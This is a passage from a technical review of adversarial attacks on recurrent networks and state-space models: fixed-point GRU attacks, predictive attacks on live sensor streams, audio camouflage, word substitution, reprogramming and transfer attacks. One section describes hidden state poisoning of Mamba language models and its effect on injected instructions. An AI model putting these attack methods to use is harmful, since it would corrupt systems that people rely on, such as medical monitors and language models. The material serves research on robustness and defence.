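Since δ appears on both sides, the attacker starts with a guess, substitutes it into the right-hand side and repeats with the result. If α is small enough, this converges to a single solution, a fixed point. For example, with F = tanh(x) − h, x = 0, e = 1 and α = 0.5, starting from zero gives 0.5, 0.462 and 0.467, and the values settle near 0.467. The unperturbed slope alone would give 0.5. As α shrinks, the direction of the fixed point approaches that of the gradient of ½‖e‖² with respect to the input.

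The two states are identical at the start of the sequence, so e is zero and δ = 0 solves the equation. The attacker therefore has to separate them first with a small change. The method also works with any bounded vector in place of e, so a targeted attacker could use the direction in which V_a decreases.

Solving the equation afresh at every step is slow. The dynamic fixed-point attack instead lets δ follow the solution as it moves:

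τ · dδ/dt = α Bᵀ e − δ.

Deka and colleagues prove that the distance between δ and the exact solution shrinks exponentially to a remainder proportional to the constant τ. In their Python implementation, this attack ran more than four times as fast as the fixed-point attack. They also ran it from 1,000 random starting values of δ, and the GRU misclassified the signal every time.

| Attack | Work at each step | Needs future inputs | Speed |
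|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback rule | One matrix of derivatives | No | Fastest |
| Dynamic fixed-point | One average B, from several such matrices | No | Over four times as fast as fixed-point |
| Fixed-point | Several averages B | No | Slowest of the step-by-step attacks |
| Optimal control | Optimisation over the whole sequence | Yes | Slower than all three |

### Results on sine waves and digits

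The two-unit sine-wave GRU reads 100 samples and classifies about 97 per cent of test signals correctly. With ε = 0.15, the feedback rule could change the predicted class in both directions. In one example, the GRU classified a wave correctly with more than 95 per cent confidence before the attack and assigned it to the other class with more than 99 per cent confidence afterwards. Since there are only two classes, this shows no more control than an untargeted attack would.

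For a larger test, Deka and colleagues trained a simple recurrent network with 56 hidden units to read images of handwritten digits one row at a time. It classified 96 per cent of 10,000 test images correctly. Its accuracy under attack was:

| Largest change to a pixel (scale 0 to 1) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 61.34% |
| 0.1 | 29.76% |
| 0.2 | 12.83% |
| 0.3 | 10.29% |

At 0.1, the attack made the network misclassify at least 69 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. At 0.3, the network was about as accurate as random guessing among ten digits. The attack was untargeted, so these accuracies don't show how often an attacker could get one chosen digit. The paper's best evidence of targeted success is its test on six activities, where the fixed-point attack produced the chosen label in about a quarter of attempts.

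### What the existence theorem guarantees

Deka and colleagues also prove that, for any input sequence, some perturbation makes the attacked state move steadily away from the original one, provided that μ(−A) < 0 throughout. The matrix measure μ limits how fast the gap between the two states can grow or shrink. When μ(−A) is negative, the gap grows even if the attacker stops perturbing the input, so the network's own dynamics cause most of the growth.

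The theorem guarantees that the hidden states separate, but not that an attack succeeds. Two states can be far apart and still lie in the same class region, in which case the label doesn't change and both untargeted and targeted attacks fail. If the state does leave the region, it may enter one other than the attacker's target, and a targeted attack still fails.

Its condition is also very demanding. For the simple network h_t = tanh(U h_{t-1} + W x_t + b), Deka and colleagues reduce it to

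cosh²(z_i) + Σ_{j≠i} |U_ij| < U_ii,

where z_i is the value that enters the tanh of unit i. This has to hold for every unit and for every state with entries between −1 and 1.

No weights can satisfy this, by the following argument, which is not in the paper. As the state ranges over all permitted values, its contribution to z_i takes every value between −s and s, where s is the sum of the absolute weights in row i of U. Since s is at least U_ii, |z_i| reaches at least U_ii for some state, whatever the input and b_i add. Because cosh²(a) is greater than a for every number a, the left-hand side exceeds U_ii at that state.

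The paper also says the condition follows from a simpler inequality, 2‖U_i‖₁ + W_i x + b_i + 0.8 < 2U_ii, where ‖U_i‖₁ is the same sum of absolute weights. A network with one unit, a weight of 2 and W_i x + b_i = −1 satisfies this inequality, since 3.8 is less than 4. But it violates the condition when the state is −1, because z is then −3 and cosh²(z) is about 101, far above 2.

The same conclusion follows without algebra from the state being bounded. If every gap grew at some minimum rate everywhere, it would eventually become wider than the space of possible states. This argument also applies to GRUs, whose states are bounded too.

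The condition can still hold in part of the state space. For h_t = tanh(2h_{t-1}), it holds while the state is between about −0.44 and 0.44. It fails outside that range, including near 0.96 and −0.96, where the state eventually settles. The theorem is therefore best read as applying to states that have not yet settled. The successful attacks on the GRUs don't depend on the theorem, since those networks cannot satisfy its condition everywhere either.

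By contrast, *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks* (2020) derives conditions on a GRU's weights under which the effect of different starting states fades, and the remaining gap between the hidden states stays within a limit that depends on the largest difference between the inputs. In the earlier one-number example with λ = 0.9, the limit is 10ε. An attacker who needs to move the state further than that can't succeed, however long the sequence. According to the paper, these conditions may be very conservative, so a GRU that fails them isn't necessarily easy to steer.

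### Overwriting the state of a language model

An attacker can also try to erase what the hidden state contains. Le Mercier and colleagues found in 2026 that short inputs can do this to Mamba language models. They call the attack hidden state poisoning, although it would count as evasion in NIST's terms.

The weakness comes from A_t, the input-dependent matrix that multiplies the old state at each step. Its entries lie between 0 and 1, and some tokens make them small enough to erase much of that state. If every entry stays at or below 0.3 for six tokens, at most about 0.07 per cent of the old state survives within that layer.

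To measure the damage, Le Mercier and colleagues gave models a scientific abstract, then a short adversarial phrase, then six unrelated abstracts, and finally true-or-false questions about the first abstract. They scored the answers on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect. Averaged over seven phrases, the score of a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters fell from 0.242 to about 0.09, a drop of 62 per cent. Its accuracy fell from about 62 to 55 per cent, so the model was not good at the task even without the adversarial phrases. Five of the seven phrases caused a statistically significant drop.

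A Transformer of the same size scored close to chance even without the phrases, so it makes a poor comparison. A stronger Transformer answered almost every question correctly with or without the phrases. Jamba, a hybrid in which seven-eighths of the layers are Mamba layers, did too, probably because its attention layers could recover the lost information.

These attacks aim to make the model lose information. The attacker doesn't choose a particular answer, so there are no target labels to compare with the output and TASR doesn't apply. In a separate test, Le Mercier and colleagues placed similar phrases before an injected instruction, which specified what the attacker wanted the model to do. Jamba's attack success score rose from 0.49 to 0.74. For two Transformers, the score rose from 0.40 to 0.51 in one and fell from 0.27 to 0.17 in the other.

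Most phrases that the researchers optimised to overwrite the first layer's state did less damage than ordinary-language phrases, so overwriting that state is not enough to cause the largest drops. The drops were most closely related to unusually large outputs from a group of middle layers. This is consistent with *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model*, which found that Mamba's middle and late layers influence its output most. *CLASP* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, uses these layer outputs to detect the attack and reports an F1 score of 99.3 per cent for whole documents.

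Control over the outputs of state-space models is less well studied. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) tested untargeted attacks on a state-space forecaster. The attacks raised its average error on road traffic data from 0.012 to 0.069. The paper did not test attacks that steer the forecaster towards a specific false prediction, and leaves them to future work.

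## Attacking a live stream without seeing future inputs

When an attacker alters a wristband's readings live, the feedback rule of Deka and colleagues ignores later outputs, and optimal control needs readings that don't exist yet. The framework of Joe and colleagues instead lets the attacker guess the future inputs, plan a perturbation for them, and revise the plan as real readings arrive.

### One change at a time

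The attacker has a target for every step, and the targets can change over time. If ℓ_i is the loss towards the target at step i, the goal is to

minimise Σ_i γ_i ℓ_i, subject to ‖δ_i‖_∞ ≤ ε for every i.

The weight γ_i sets how much step i contributes to the loss. Setting every weight to 1 gives the ordinary summed loss, while setting the last weight to 1 and the others to 0 counts only the final output.

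At step t, the attacker chooses δ_t to minimise what remains of this sum:

γ_t ℓ_t + Σ_{i>t} γ_i ℓ_i.

The attacker can calculate the first term exactly. The second also depends on inputs that haven't arrived yet.

This setup assumes the attacker can read x_t and alter it without delay before the victim processes it. Malicious software on the wristband could do that, but someone playing noise across a room could not, because the sound they want to disturb has already reached the microphone.

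Ignoring the second term weakens the attack on the three-step network h_t = 0.5h_{t-1} + x_t, again with inputs of 1, a bound of 0.1 and a target of 2 for y_3 alone. An attacker who considers only the current loss has no reason to alter x_1 or x_2, and raising x_3 alone increases y_3 from 1.75 to 1.85. An attacker who looks ahead raises all three inputs and brings y_3 to 1.925. With the same bound, looking ahead reduces the squared error from 0.0225 to 0.0056, a factor of four.

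### Four ways to treat the future

Joe and colleagues compare four attacks, which differ in what they use for the missing inputs:

| Attack | Future inputs | Possible on a live stream |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | None; it minimises only the current loss | Yes |
| Clairvoyant | The true ones | No |
| Predictive | Forecasts from a trained model | Yes, if the computation is fast enough |
| IID | Random draws from past data | Yes, if the computation is fast enough |

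IID stands for "independent and identically distributed". The attacker draws each future input at random from stored data, regardless of what came before, and so doesn't have to train or run a forecasting model.

The three-step network shows why random inputs can work as a forecast. Raising x_1 by 0.1 raises y_3 by 0.025 whatever the later inputs are, so the attacker needs the forecast only to tell whether y_3 would be below or above 2 without the perturbation. If the attacker expects 0.8 for each remaining input when the true value is 1, the attacker still chooses the best perturbation.

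However, a forecast on the wrong side of the target harms the attack. Suppose the attacker expects 1.5 for each remaining input. The predicted y_3 is then 2.5, so the attacker lowers x_1 to 0.9. At step 2 the prediction is still above 2, so the attacker lowers x_2 as well. At step 3 the true input turns out to be 1, and raising it to 1.1 brings y_3 to only 1.775. The Greedy attack, which uses no forecast, reached 1.85.

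### The Predictive attack step by step

The Predictive attack uses a second recurrent network, trained on example streams, to generate future inputs. At each time step t it works as follows:

1. From the inputs so far, generate possible values for the next K inputs.
2. Start with candidate perturbations for the current input and the K forecast ones.
3. Run a copy of the victim from its current, already perturbed hidden state. Add the current loss to the average loss over the generated futures.
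4. Move every candidate perturbation by a small signed gradient step that lowers this total. Return it to within ε and keep the altered input within the valid range of the data.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, by default 100 times.
6. Apply only δ_t and discard the rest of the plan. When x_{t+1} arrives, start again.

This is PGD inside the kind of replanning loop that Chen and Zhu used for economic forecasts. The plan for later steps matters even though the attacker discards it, because the best δ_t depends on what the attacker can do afterwards.

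K is called the lookahead, and K = 0 gives the Greedy attack. A larger K includes more of the outputs that δ_t will affect, but forecasts get worse further into the future, and each gradient step takes longer. Joe and colleagues found that the attack's performance rose with K up to a point and then fell, which they attribute to incorrect forecasts of distant inputs.

The victim's memory also limits how far ahead it is useful to plan. In the three-step network, a change loses half its effect at every step, so only about 3 per cent remains after five steps and planning further ahead adds little. If each step kept 0.9 of the effect instead of 0.5, 59 per cent would remain after five steps, and an attacker who planned only that far ahead would miss much of the change's effect.

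### Results on six tasks

Joe and colleagues attacked recurrent networks on six tasks. The steering network has convolutional layers before an LSTM, and the other five networks each have a single LSTM layer followed by two ordinary layers.

| Task | Numbers per step | Steps | Output at each step | Performance without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, read by column | 28 | 28 | 3 or 8 | accuracy 0.96 |
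| Clothing images, read by column | 28 | 28 | one of 10 types | accuracy 0.71 |
| Hospital mortality | 76 | 48 | death or survival | AUC 0.86 |
| User (who is wearing the sensor) | 3 | 50 | one of 22 people | accuracy 0.61 |
| Steering | 4,096 | 20 | angle | mean squared error 0.05 |
| Electricity use | 22 | 50 | consumption | mean squared error 0.01 |

(AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of patients by risk.)

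The Predictive attack reached 98 per cent of the Clairvoyant attack's TASR and 138 per cent of the Greedy attack's. The IID attack did almost as well, with 93 per cent of the Predictive attack's performance. Most of the benefit of looking ahead therefore comes from accounting for how the victim's state carries a change forward, and much less from knowing which inputs will arrive.

The IID attack came closest to the Predictive attack on the mortality task. Joe and colleagues suggest that the victim model relies heavily on its hidden state, since a patient's condition may depend on measurements from several hours earlier.

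The Predictive attack reached a TASR of 0.85 with ε = 0.15 on the mortality task, but only 0.54 on the User task, even with ε = 0.5. That bound is not small, since it lets the attacker move each reading by half its full range. The number of inputs probably explains part of the gap between the tasks, because an attacker can change 76 numbers at each step of the mortality task but only three in the User task.

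Speed decides whether any of this works on a real stream. Joe and colleagues measured how long the Predictive attack takes per step to reach 90 per cent of its full performance:

| Task | Computing time per step | Time between inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital mortality | 0.03 s | 3,600 s |
| Electricity use | 0.05 s | 600 s |
| Steering | 0.25 s | about 0.03 s |

The attacker has ample time on the slow streams. On the steering task, about eight camera frames pass while the attacker computes the perturbation for one, so the published steering results come from a simulation that waits for the attacker. Without that wait, the perturbation would have to be applied to a later frame, for which it was not optimised. Joe and colleagues expect that dedicated hardware or a smaller forecasting model could shorten the computation.

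### When the forecasts are poor

To test how much the attack depends on its forecasts, Joe and colleagues mixed each forecast input x̂ with random noise e, drawn evenly from the valid range:

x̂^η = (1 − η)x̂ + ηe.

At η = 0.4, noise makes up 40 per cent of the forecast. The first four rows below give TASR and the last gives TMSE (lower is better for the attacker). The final column is calculated from the others.

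| Task | ε | K | Predictive, η = 0 | Predictive, η = 0.4 | Greedy | Share of the lead over Greedy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.08 | 8 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 80% |
| Clothing | 0.30 | 8 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 85% |
| Mortality | 0.15 | 32 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 85% |
| User | 0.30 | 10 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 | none |
| Steering (TMSE) | 0.05 | 16 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 67% |

With degraded forecasts, the attack kept at least two thirds of its lead over the Greedy attack on four of the five tasks. On the User task it scored 0.25, below Greedy's 0.28, just as the attack with a forecast of 1.5 fell below Greedy in the three-step network. Joe and colleagues conclude that the attack still beats Greedy with degraded forecasts, and they describe Greedy as a lower bound. Given the User result, both claims are too general. Each score is an average over three retrained victims and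 the table gives no spread, so a gap of 0.03 could be chance. But even with undegraded forecasts, the lead on this task was only 0.06.

### Restricting errors to a chosen window

An attacker may want false outputs only during a certain period, for example because a nurse checks the monitor at other times. For this case, Joe and colleagues use a loss that measures distance to the attacker's target from step a to step b, with a weight of 1, and distance to the correct output at all other steps, with a weight of τ.

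Suppose the window contains only step 3 of the three-step network, with y_3 = 2 as the target. The correct outputs before it are 1 and 1.5. These are the best perturbations for three values of τ, using squared error:

| Weight τ outside the window | Changes to x_1, x_2, x_3 | y_1 | y_2 | y_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.65 | 1.925 |
| 1 | 0, 0.06, 0.1 | 1 | 1.56 | 1.88 |
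| Very large | 0, 0, 0.1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.85 |

Preparing the state for the window also disturbs the outputs before the window. The more the attacker penalises those early errors, the less preparation is possible, until the result is the same as Greedy's. This trade-off is as severe as possible in this network because its output is its hidden state. In a larger network, an attacker may be able to change parts of the state that don't yet affect the output.

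In the experiments, the window was the last quarter of each sequence, and the weight outside it was 0, 0.05 or 1. With a weight of 0, errors appeared before the window began. With a positive weight, errors rose mainly after the window began, on the digit, clothing, mortality and steering tasks. Choosing the weight meant balancing more damage inside the window against fewer errors outside it. The published plots show how often the predicted label was wrong or, for steering, how far the prediction was from the true value. For clothing, which has ten classes, they don't show how often the model predicted the attacker's target label.

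Joe and colleagues also tested an untargeted "surprise" objective, which maximises the difference between the largest error and the average error. The idea is that a sudden jerk of the steering wheel is more dangerous than a gradual drift of the same size. At ε = 0.08, this difference was about 2.09 times as large as with the ordinary Predictive and Greedy attacks.

### Learning the attack in advance

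The Predictive attack solves a new optimisation problem at every step. An attacker can avoid this by training a network beforehand to output perturbations directly. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) takes this approach for spoken commands, where only the classification of the whole one-second recording counts.

An attacker on a live stream faces a trade-off between observing and acting. As the recording plays, the attacker hears more of it but has less left to alter. A delay of d samples makes the trade-off worse, because the attacker can base the perturbation at step t only on inputs up to step t − d − 1.

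The attack adds five bursts of noise, each lasting 0.01 seconds, and the attacker decides only when to play them. The method has two stages:

1. An "expert" that hears the complete recording searches for the best five moments. It needs only the victim's confidence scores, not its gradients.
2. A network with three LSTM layers learns to predict those moments from the part of the recording heard so far. It updates its prediction every 0.01 seconds and plays a burst as soon as a predicted moment arrives.

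In the second stage, imitation learning, the network learns to copy the expert's decisions without access to the expert's information. In this experiment, the attacker uses the recurrent network. The victim is a convolutional network that distinguishes ten words, and the attack is untargeted.

At the loudest setting, the live attack changed the victim model's output for 43.5 per cent of recordings, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best expert. Missing information about the future accounts for little of the timing error. The bursts were on average 0.1135 seconds away from the expert's choice, and the network's predictions were still off by 0.1091 seconds when it was given the full recording. Gong and colleagues conclude that the main problem was imitating the expert, whose random search could give different answers for the same recording.

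Joe and colleagues rebuilt the imitation attack for their four recurrent classifiers and compared it with the Predictive attack, counting only wrong final outputs. The Predictive attack achieved 88 to 100 per cent of the performance of an expert that sees the whole input, and the imitation attack achieved 24 to 94 per cent. The imitation attack is faster because it needs no optimisation while the stream is running, so it could still be used where the Predictive attack is too slow.

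Attacks on live speech must be even faster. Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021), in *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, wanted to stop nearby devices from transcribing a conversation. They considered predicting the coming speech itself infeasible, so they trained a convolutional network to predict a perturbation that would work for many possible continuations. The network takes the last two seconds of audio as input and outputs half a second of quiet noise to play half a second later.

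Their main victim was DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser with recurrent layers, and the goal was untargeted. The table gives the word error rate, which can exceed 100 per cent because a transcript may contain extra words:

| Attack | Word error rate | Time to compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | – |
| PGD on the last two seconds, applied to later speech | 20.5% | at least 3.13 s |
| Predicted perturbation | 80.2% | 0.014 s |
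| PGD on the complete recording | 100.9% | at least 3.13 s |

Chiquier and colleagues didn't penalise PGD for its slowness, but a perturbation it optimised for speech that had already passed was still nearly useless on the speech that followed. The steering attack would face the same problem if it ran several frames late.

Attackers can now use language models to predict a speaker's next words. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) transcribe what a speaker has said so far, have a language model continue the text, and feed both the sound and the text to a network that generates the noise. On Wav2Vec 2.0, a transformer-based recogniser, this untargeted attack raised the word error rate from about 2 to 35.6 per cent, roughly three times the rate achieved by Chiquier and colleagues' method. Producing three seconds of noise took 0.6 seconds on average.

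When there was no delay before the noise began, the attack of Xie and colleagues outperformed PGD with access to the complete recording. An attacker with more information can always copy one with less, so PGD can't have found the best perturbation. The Clairvoyant attack relies on offline methods such as PGD, so it may also fall short of the best possible attack. The Predictive attack came within 2 per cent of the Clairvoyant attack, but it may be further from the best possible one.

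### One reading in many windows

Unlike the models that Joe and colleagues attacked, many forecasting models start afresh for every forecast and read a window of recent values. With a 96-hour window, each hourly reading is used in up to 96 forecasts. An attack that optimises each window separately usually assigns a different change to the same reading each time. The reading has only one recorded value, so the attacker can't make all of these changes.

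Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, therefore allow only one change p_t per time stamp. To find it, they add up the gradients from every window that contains the reading:

g_t = Σ_n ∂ℓ_n/∂x_t, over all windows n that include time t.

The attack then takes signed steps with momentum, keeping each change within 10 per cent of the reading. It is untargeted, but a targeted attacker could use the same sum and measure each window's loss against a target.

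One of the four attacked models, SegRNN, is recurrent. The attack raised its mean squared error by 10.6 per cent on electrical transformer data, 14.8 per cent on electricity use and 4.0 per cent on road traffic. The best of the older attacks raised it by 6.6, 8.6 and 0.3 per cent. The comparison favours the new attack because Su and colleagues made the older attacks consistent by choosing at random among their conflicting changes.

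Consistent attacks do much less damage. On the traffic data, attacking each window separately raised the error of TimesNet, a convolutional forecaster, by up to 105 per cent, while the consistent attack raised it by about 15 per cent. Success rates from separately attacked windows may therefore greatly overstate what an attacker could do to a real data stream.

The method still doesn't work on a live stream, because the change to a reading at noon depends on windows that end as many as 95 steps later and on the true values the model is supposed to predict from those windows.

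Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil (2026), in *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*, impose all three restrictions (overlapping windows, a fixed past and an unknown future). They attack a convolutional network that decides how much capacity a mobile network should reserve. For each new traffic reading, the attacker tests on the model whether to leave the reading unchanged, raise it by ε or lower it by ε, and picks the option with the highest estimated loss.

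That estimate requires a forecast of the true traffic, which they simulated by adding noise to the real values. With fairly accurate forecasts and ε at 10 per cent of peak traffic, the loss rose from 0.13 to 0.31, about 2.4 times its original value, compared with about 3.1 times with perfect knowledge of the future. The attacker using forecasts achieved about two thirds of the increase that perfect knowledge gave, far below the 98 per cent that Joe and colleagues report for TASR.

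The two results don't conflict, because the attackers need information about the future for different reasons. The attacker in Miermont and colleagues' work wants the forecast to be wrong and has to estimate the true value to know which direction increases the error. A targeted attacker chooses the value to aim for and doesn't need to know the true one. Miermont and colleagues consider only the next forecast, which depends entirely on readings already observed, so a targeted version of their attack would not need to estimate the future.

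### Choosing when to attack

An attacker may also want to alter only a few readings to save effort or avoid detection. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (2021) treats this as a version of the secretary problem, in which an employer must accept or reject each candidate on the spot. The attacker may alter only k items in a stream and tries to pick those on which the model is easiest to fool. The choice is harder when the model is recurrent, because the benefit of altering one step depends on which others the attacker alters.

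The INTARG attack of Tokgoz and colleagues targets the time steps where the victim's predictions are most uncertain. It is untargeted in that it does not push the forecast towards a chosen value. The victim is a convolutional network that forecasts electricity use one step ahead. The attacker keeps only a fixed-size buffer of recent data and uses it to calculate a prediction interval, a range likely to contain the next value. To attack about 10 per cent of steps, the attacker acts whenever the current interval is among the widest tenth of recent ones.

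The rule selects steps with wide intervals. A wide interval means low confidence, but Tokgoz and colleagues describe these as the steps where the model is most confident. They also say that intervals widen when demand is volatile. The rule therefore selects the steps that are hardest to predict, where the error would be large even without an attack.

This affects their main result, because they count the error only at attacked steps. Their comparison attack perturbs a similar share of steps without using uncertainty, so its steps are easier to predict on average. The figures for one iterative gradient attack on household data suggest how much this matters:

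| ε | Error at steps chosen by INTARG | Error of the comparison attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.280 | 0.129 | 2.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.289 | 0.203 | 1.42 |
| 0.15 | 0.310 | 0.287 | 1.08 |

Tripling the perturbation bound more than doubled the error under the comparison attack but raised the error under INTARG by only 11 per cent. If the perturbations caused most of the error at the steps INTARG chose, tripling their size should have had a larger effect. The error at the same steps without an attack would show how much the perturbations added, but the results tables don't include it.

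## Attacks with restricted edits or without the model's parameters

A gradient step changes an input value slightly, which works for a sensor reading but not for a word. A text classifier first turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, and only the embeddings of words in its dictionary are valid inputs. A slightly changed embedding does not match any word in the dictionary.

Suppose each word's embedding has two numbers, with "fine" at (0.2, 0.1) and "dull" at (−0.6, 0.4). A signed step of 0.1 might move "fine" to (0.1, 0.2), which matches no word. The nearest word is still "fine", so rounding to a real word undoes the step. The attacker has to switch to a different word, and the gradient is unreliable for predicting the effect of such a large change because it describes only the effect of small ones.

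### Replacing words in film reviews

Papernot and colleagues use the gradient only to choose the direction of the jump. Their LSTM represents each of 10,000 common words by 128 numbers. The attack works as follows:

1. Record the class that the LSTM gives the review.
2. Pick a word in the review.
3. Use the Jacobian to find whether raising each of the word's 128 numbers would raise or lower the score of that class.
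4. Search the dictionary for the word that differs from the current one in the directions that lower the score. Only the signs of the differences count.
5. Replace the word. If the class hasn't changed, go back to step 2.

The replacement word follows the gradient only roughly. If the signs were random, even the best of 10,000 words would match the gradient's sign in only about 86 of the 128 directions.

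The attack changed the LSTM's answer for all 2,000 training reviews, replacing an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words (13 per cent). The word count is more informative than the 100 per cent error rate, because the attack keeps replacing words, without limit, until the class changes. The LSTM had also classified all the training reviews correctly before the attack, but its accuracy on 500 test reviews was only 78.21 per cent. Papernot and colleagues don't report how many replacements the attack needs on the test reviews.

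The loop does not ensure that edits preserve grammar or meaning, a problem the paper leaves to future work. In the paper's example, the attack replaces the first word of "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" with "Excellent". A reader would still take this as a complaint, so the new label, positive, is wrong. But if the loop changed "terrible" to "excellent" in another review, that review might become positive, and the new label would be correct. Counting every changed label as an error can therefore overstate the attack's success.

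In *Q-FAKER* (2025), a later text attack, the attacker generates one altered sentence without seeing the victim model's parameters, training data or outputs, and tries it once. The attack is untargeted and is not specific to any architecture.

### Making a classifier perform another task

An attacker who doesn't need to keep the original text can gain far more control. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018) made trained classifiers perform new tasks without changing the classifiers' parameters. For example, a network that sorts questions by type can be made to identify the origin of surnames.

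The attacker first fixes a code that assigns each new label to one of the victim's labels. In one of their examples, "entity" stands for Korean, "location" for Scottish and "human" for Portuguese. The attacker then trains a mapping that turns each surname into a string of words from the victim's vocabulary. For the character at position i, the mapping looks at the five characters around it, t_{i−2} to t_{i+2}, and calculates

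h_i = Σ_j θ[j, t_{i+2−j}], with j from 0 to 4, and π_i = softmax(h_i).

Here θ is a table of trained numbers, and h_i contains a score for every word in the victim's vocabulary. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities, from which the attacker draws a word. With 66 characters and 1,205 words, θ has 5 × 66 × 1,205 = 397,650 entries. For a convolutional victim, the mapping turned "Hong" into "sport cremat substance university is off". The victim classified this as "entity", which the attacker's code translates as Korean.

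Sampling a word blocks the gradient, so during training the white-box version replaces each word with a weighted mixture of words and gradually sharpens the mixture until it is almost a single word. The black-box version needs the victim model's vocabulary and output labels, but not its probabilities or gradients. It gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and makes rewarded word strings more likely.

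These are the test accuracies for LSTM victims, in per cent. The last column gives the accuracy of an LSTM trained directly on the new task.

| Original task | New task | Black-box | White-box | White-box, untrained victim | Trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question type | Surname origin (5 classes) | 80.96 | 97.03 | 44.33 | 99.88 |
| Question type | Sentiment of Arabic tweets (2) | 73.50 | 87.50 | 50.00 | 87.25 |
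| Surname origin (18 classes) | Question type (6) | 68.56 | 95.23 | 28.23 | 96.70 |
| Surname origin (18 classes) | Sentiment of Arabic tweets (2) | 83.00 | 84.75 | 51.50 | 87.25 |
| Film reviews | Sentiment of Arabic tweets (2) | 80.75 | 88.25 | 50.50 | 87.25 |

With white-box access, the reprogrammed LSTMs came within about three percentage points of an LSTM trained for the task, and twice did slightly better. The black-box results are weaker. A one-layer convolutional classifier, about as simple as the mapping itself, reached 83.77 per cent on question types and 74.75 per cent on the tweets. It beat two of the five black-box attacks, so in those cases the attacker would have done better to train the small classifier than to reprogram the victim model.

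The poor results on untrained LSTMs suggest that the attack relies on what the victim has learned. The evidence is less clear for bidirectional LSTMs. After reprogramming, an untrained bidirectional LSTM classified 84.00 per cent of the tweets correctly, compared with 86.75 per cent for one trained on film reviews, so the mapping may do much of the classification itself in this case.

Reprogramming is an extreme form of targeted attack because the attacker chooses a rule for the outputs instead of a single output. One fixed mapping has to make the victim model output the label that encodes the correct answer for each new input, and the attacker doesn't know these labels in advance. Accuracy on the new task is therefore also a per-sequence targeted success rate, with the correct label as the target.

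However, the attack has no perturbation bound, since it replaces the whole input with text that looks nothing like a surname or a sensible question. It shows how much an attacker can do with complete control of the input, but not how vulnerable an LSTM is to small changes.

### Transferring an attack from a copy

An attacker who can't read the victim's parameters can train a substitute network, compute a perturbation on it and apply that perturbation to the victim. Joe and colleagues tested this with their Predictive attack, which uses forecasts of future inputs. Their test was grey-box, meaning the substitute had the victim's architecture but different parameters. The table's final column is calculated from their results.

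| Task | Classes | ε | White-box TASR | Grey-box TASR | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital mortality | 2 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 88% |
| Handwritten digits | 2 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 74% |
| Clothing images | 10 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 53% |
| User | 22 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 39% |

On average, the attack's TASR was 63 per cent of its white-box value. For steering, TMSE rose from 0.30 to 0.47 at ε = 0.06 (lower is better for the attacker).

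The average probably overstates how well control transfers. If the TASR before any attack is 0.5 for the two-class tasks and zero for the other two, the attack kept, on average, only about half of its gain over those starting values.

How much the missing parameters matter also depends on the task. For mortality, the grey-box attack did much better than the white-box Greedy attack, which had a TASR of 0.52 at the same ε, so planning ahead helped more there than knowing the exact parameters. On the User task, the grey-box attack did worse than Greedy (0.21 against 0.28), even though its bound was larger (0.5 against 0.3). It also did worse in steering, where Greedy reached a TMSE of 0.41 with a slightly smaller bound.

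The share kept falls as the number of classes rises. The tasks also differ in their inputs, bounds and starting scores, so four results can't isolate the cause, but this is the pattern to expect if a chosen output transfers less well than an error. Suppose an attacker wants the wristband to report "walking" instead of "standing" and computes a perturbation on a substitute:

| Network | Standing | Sitting | Walking |
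|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute under attack | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Victim under attack | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

The victim model differs only slightly from the one used to craft the attack, but it classifies the input as "sitting", which is wrong but isn't the label the attacker chose. The error has therefore transferred without the target label. This can't happen with two classes, because the only wrong label is the target.

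Research on image classifiers, which are not recurrent, suggests the same. Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, argue that targeted black-box attacks are difficult because a network assigns only narrow regions of inputs to the target class. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, found that some untargeted black-box attacks waste queries by drifting between wrong classes. When they made such an attack aim for whichever wrong class was leading early on, its success rate rose by up to 27 percentage points. Having a target can therefore help an attacker who is free to choose an easy one, so the difficulty of targeted attacks comes from needing a particular label.

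A recurrent victim model poses another problem when the attacker has a target at every step. If the victim's hidden state responds differently from the substitute's, the attacker computes the next perturbation for a state the victim isn't in, and the mismatch can grow over the sequence.

### Starting from the network's own mistakes

*TSFool* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2024) attacks recurrent time-series classifiers without gradients by using sequences that the network already misclassifies. To find suitable ones, it builds a simpler model of the network, a weighted automaton. The automaton divides the input range into narrow intervals and groups the network's outputs at each step into a finite set of states. For each interval, it records how often an input in that interval leads from one state to another. It classifies a sequence by multiplying the matrices of these frequencies in the order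 of the inputs.

The attack then has four steps:

1. Find a sequence that the automaton classifies correctly and the network gets wrong.
2. Find the most similar sequence of the same true class that the network gets right.
3. Move the correctly classified sequence towards the misclassified one, stopping just before the network's label changes.
4. Add a little noise in the same direction, at randomly chosen time steps, to cross the boundary.

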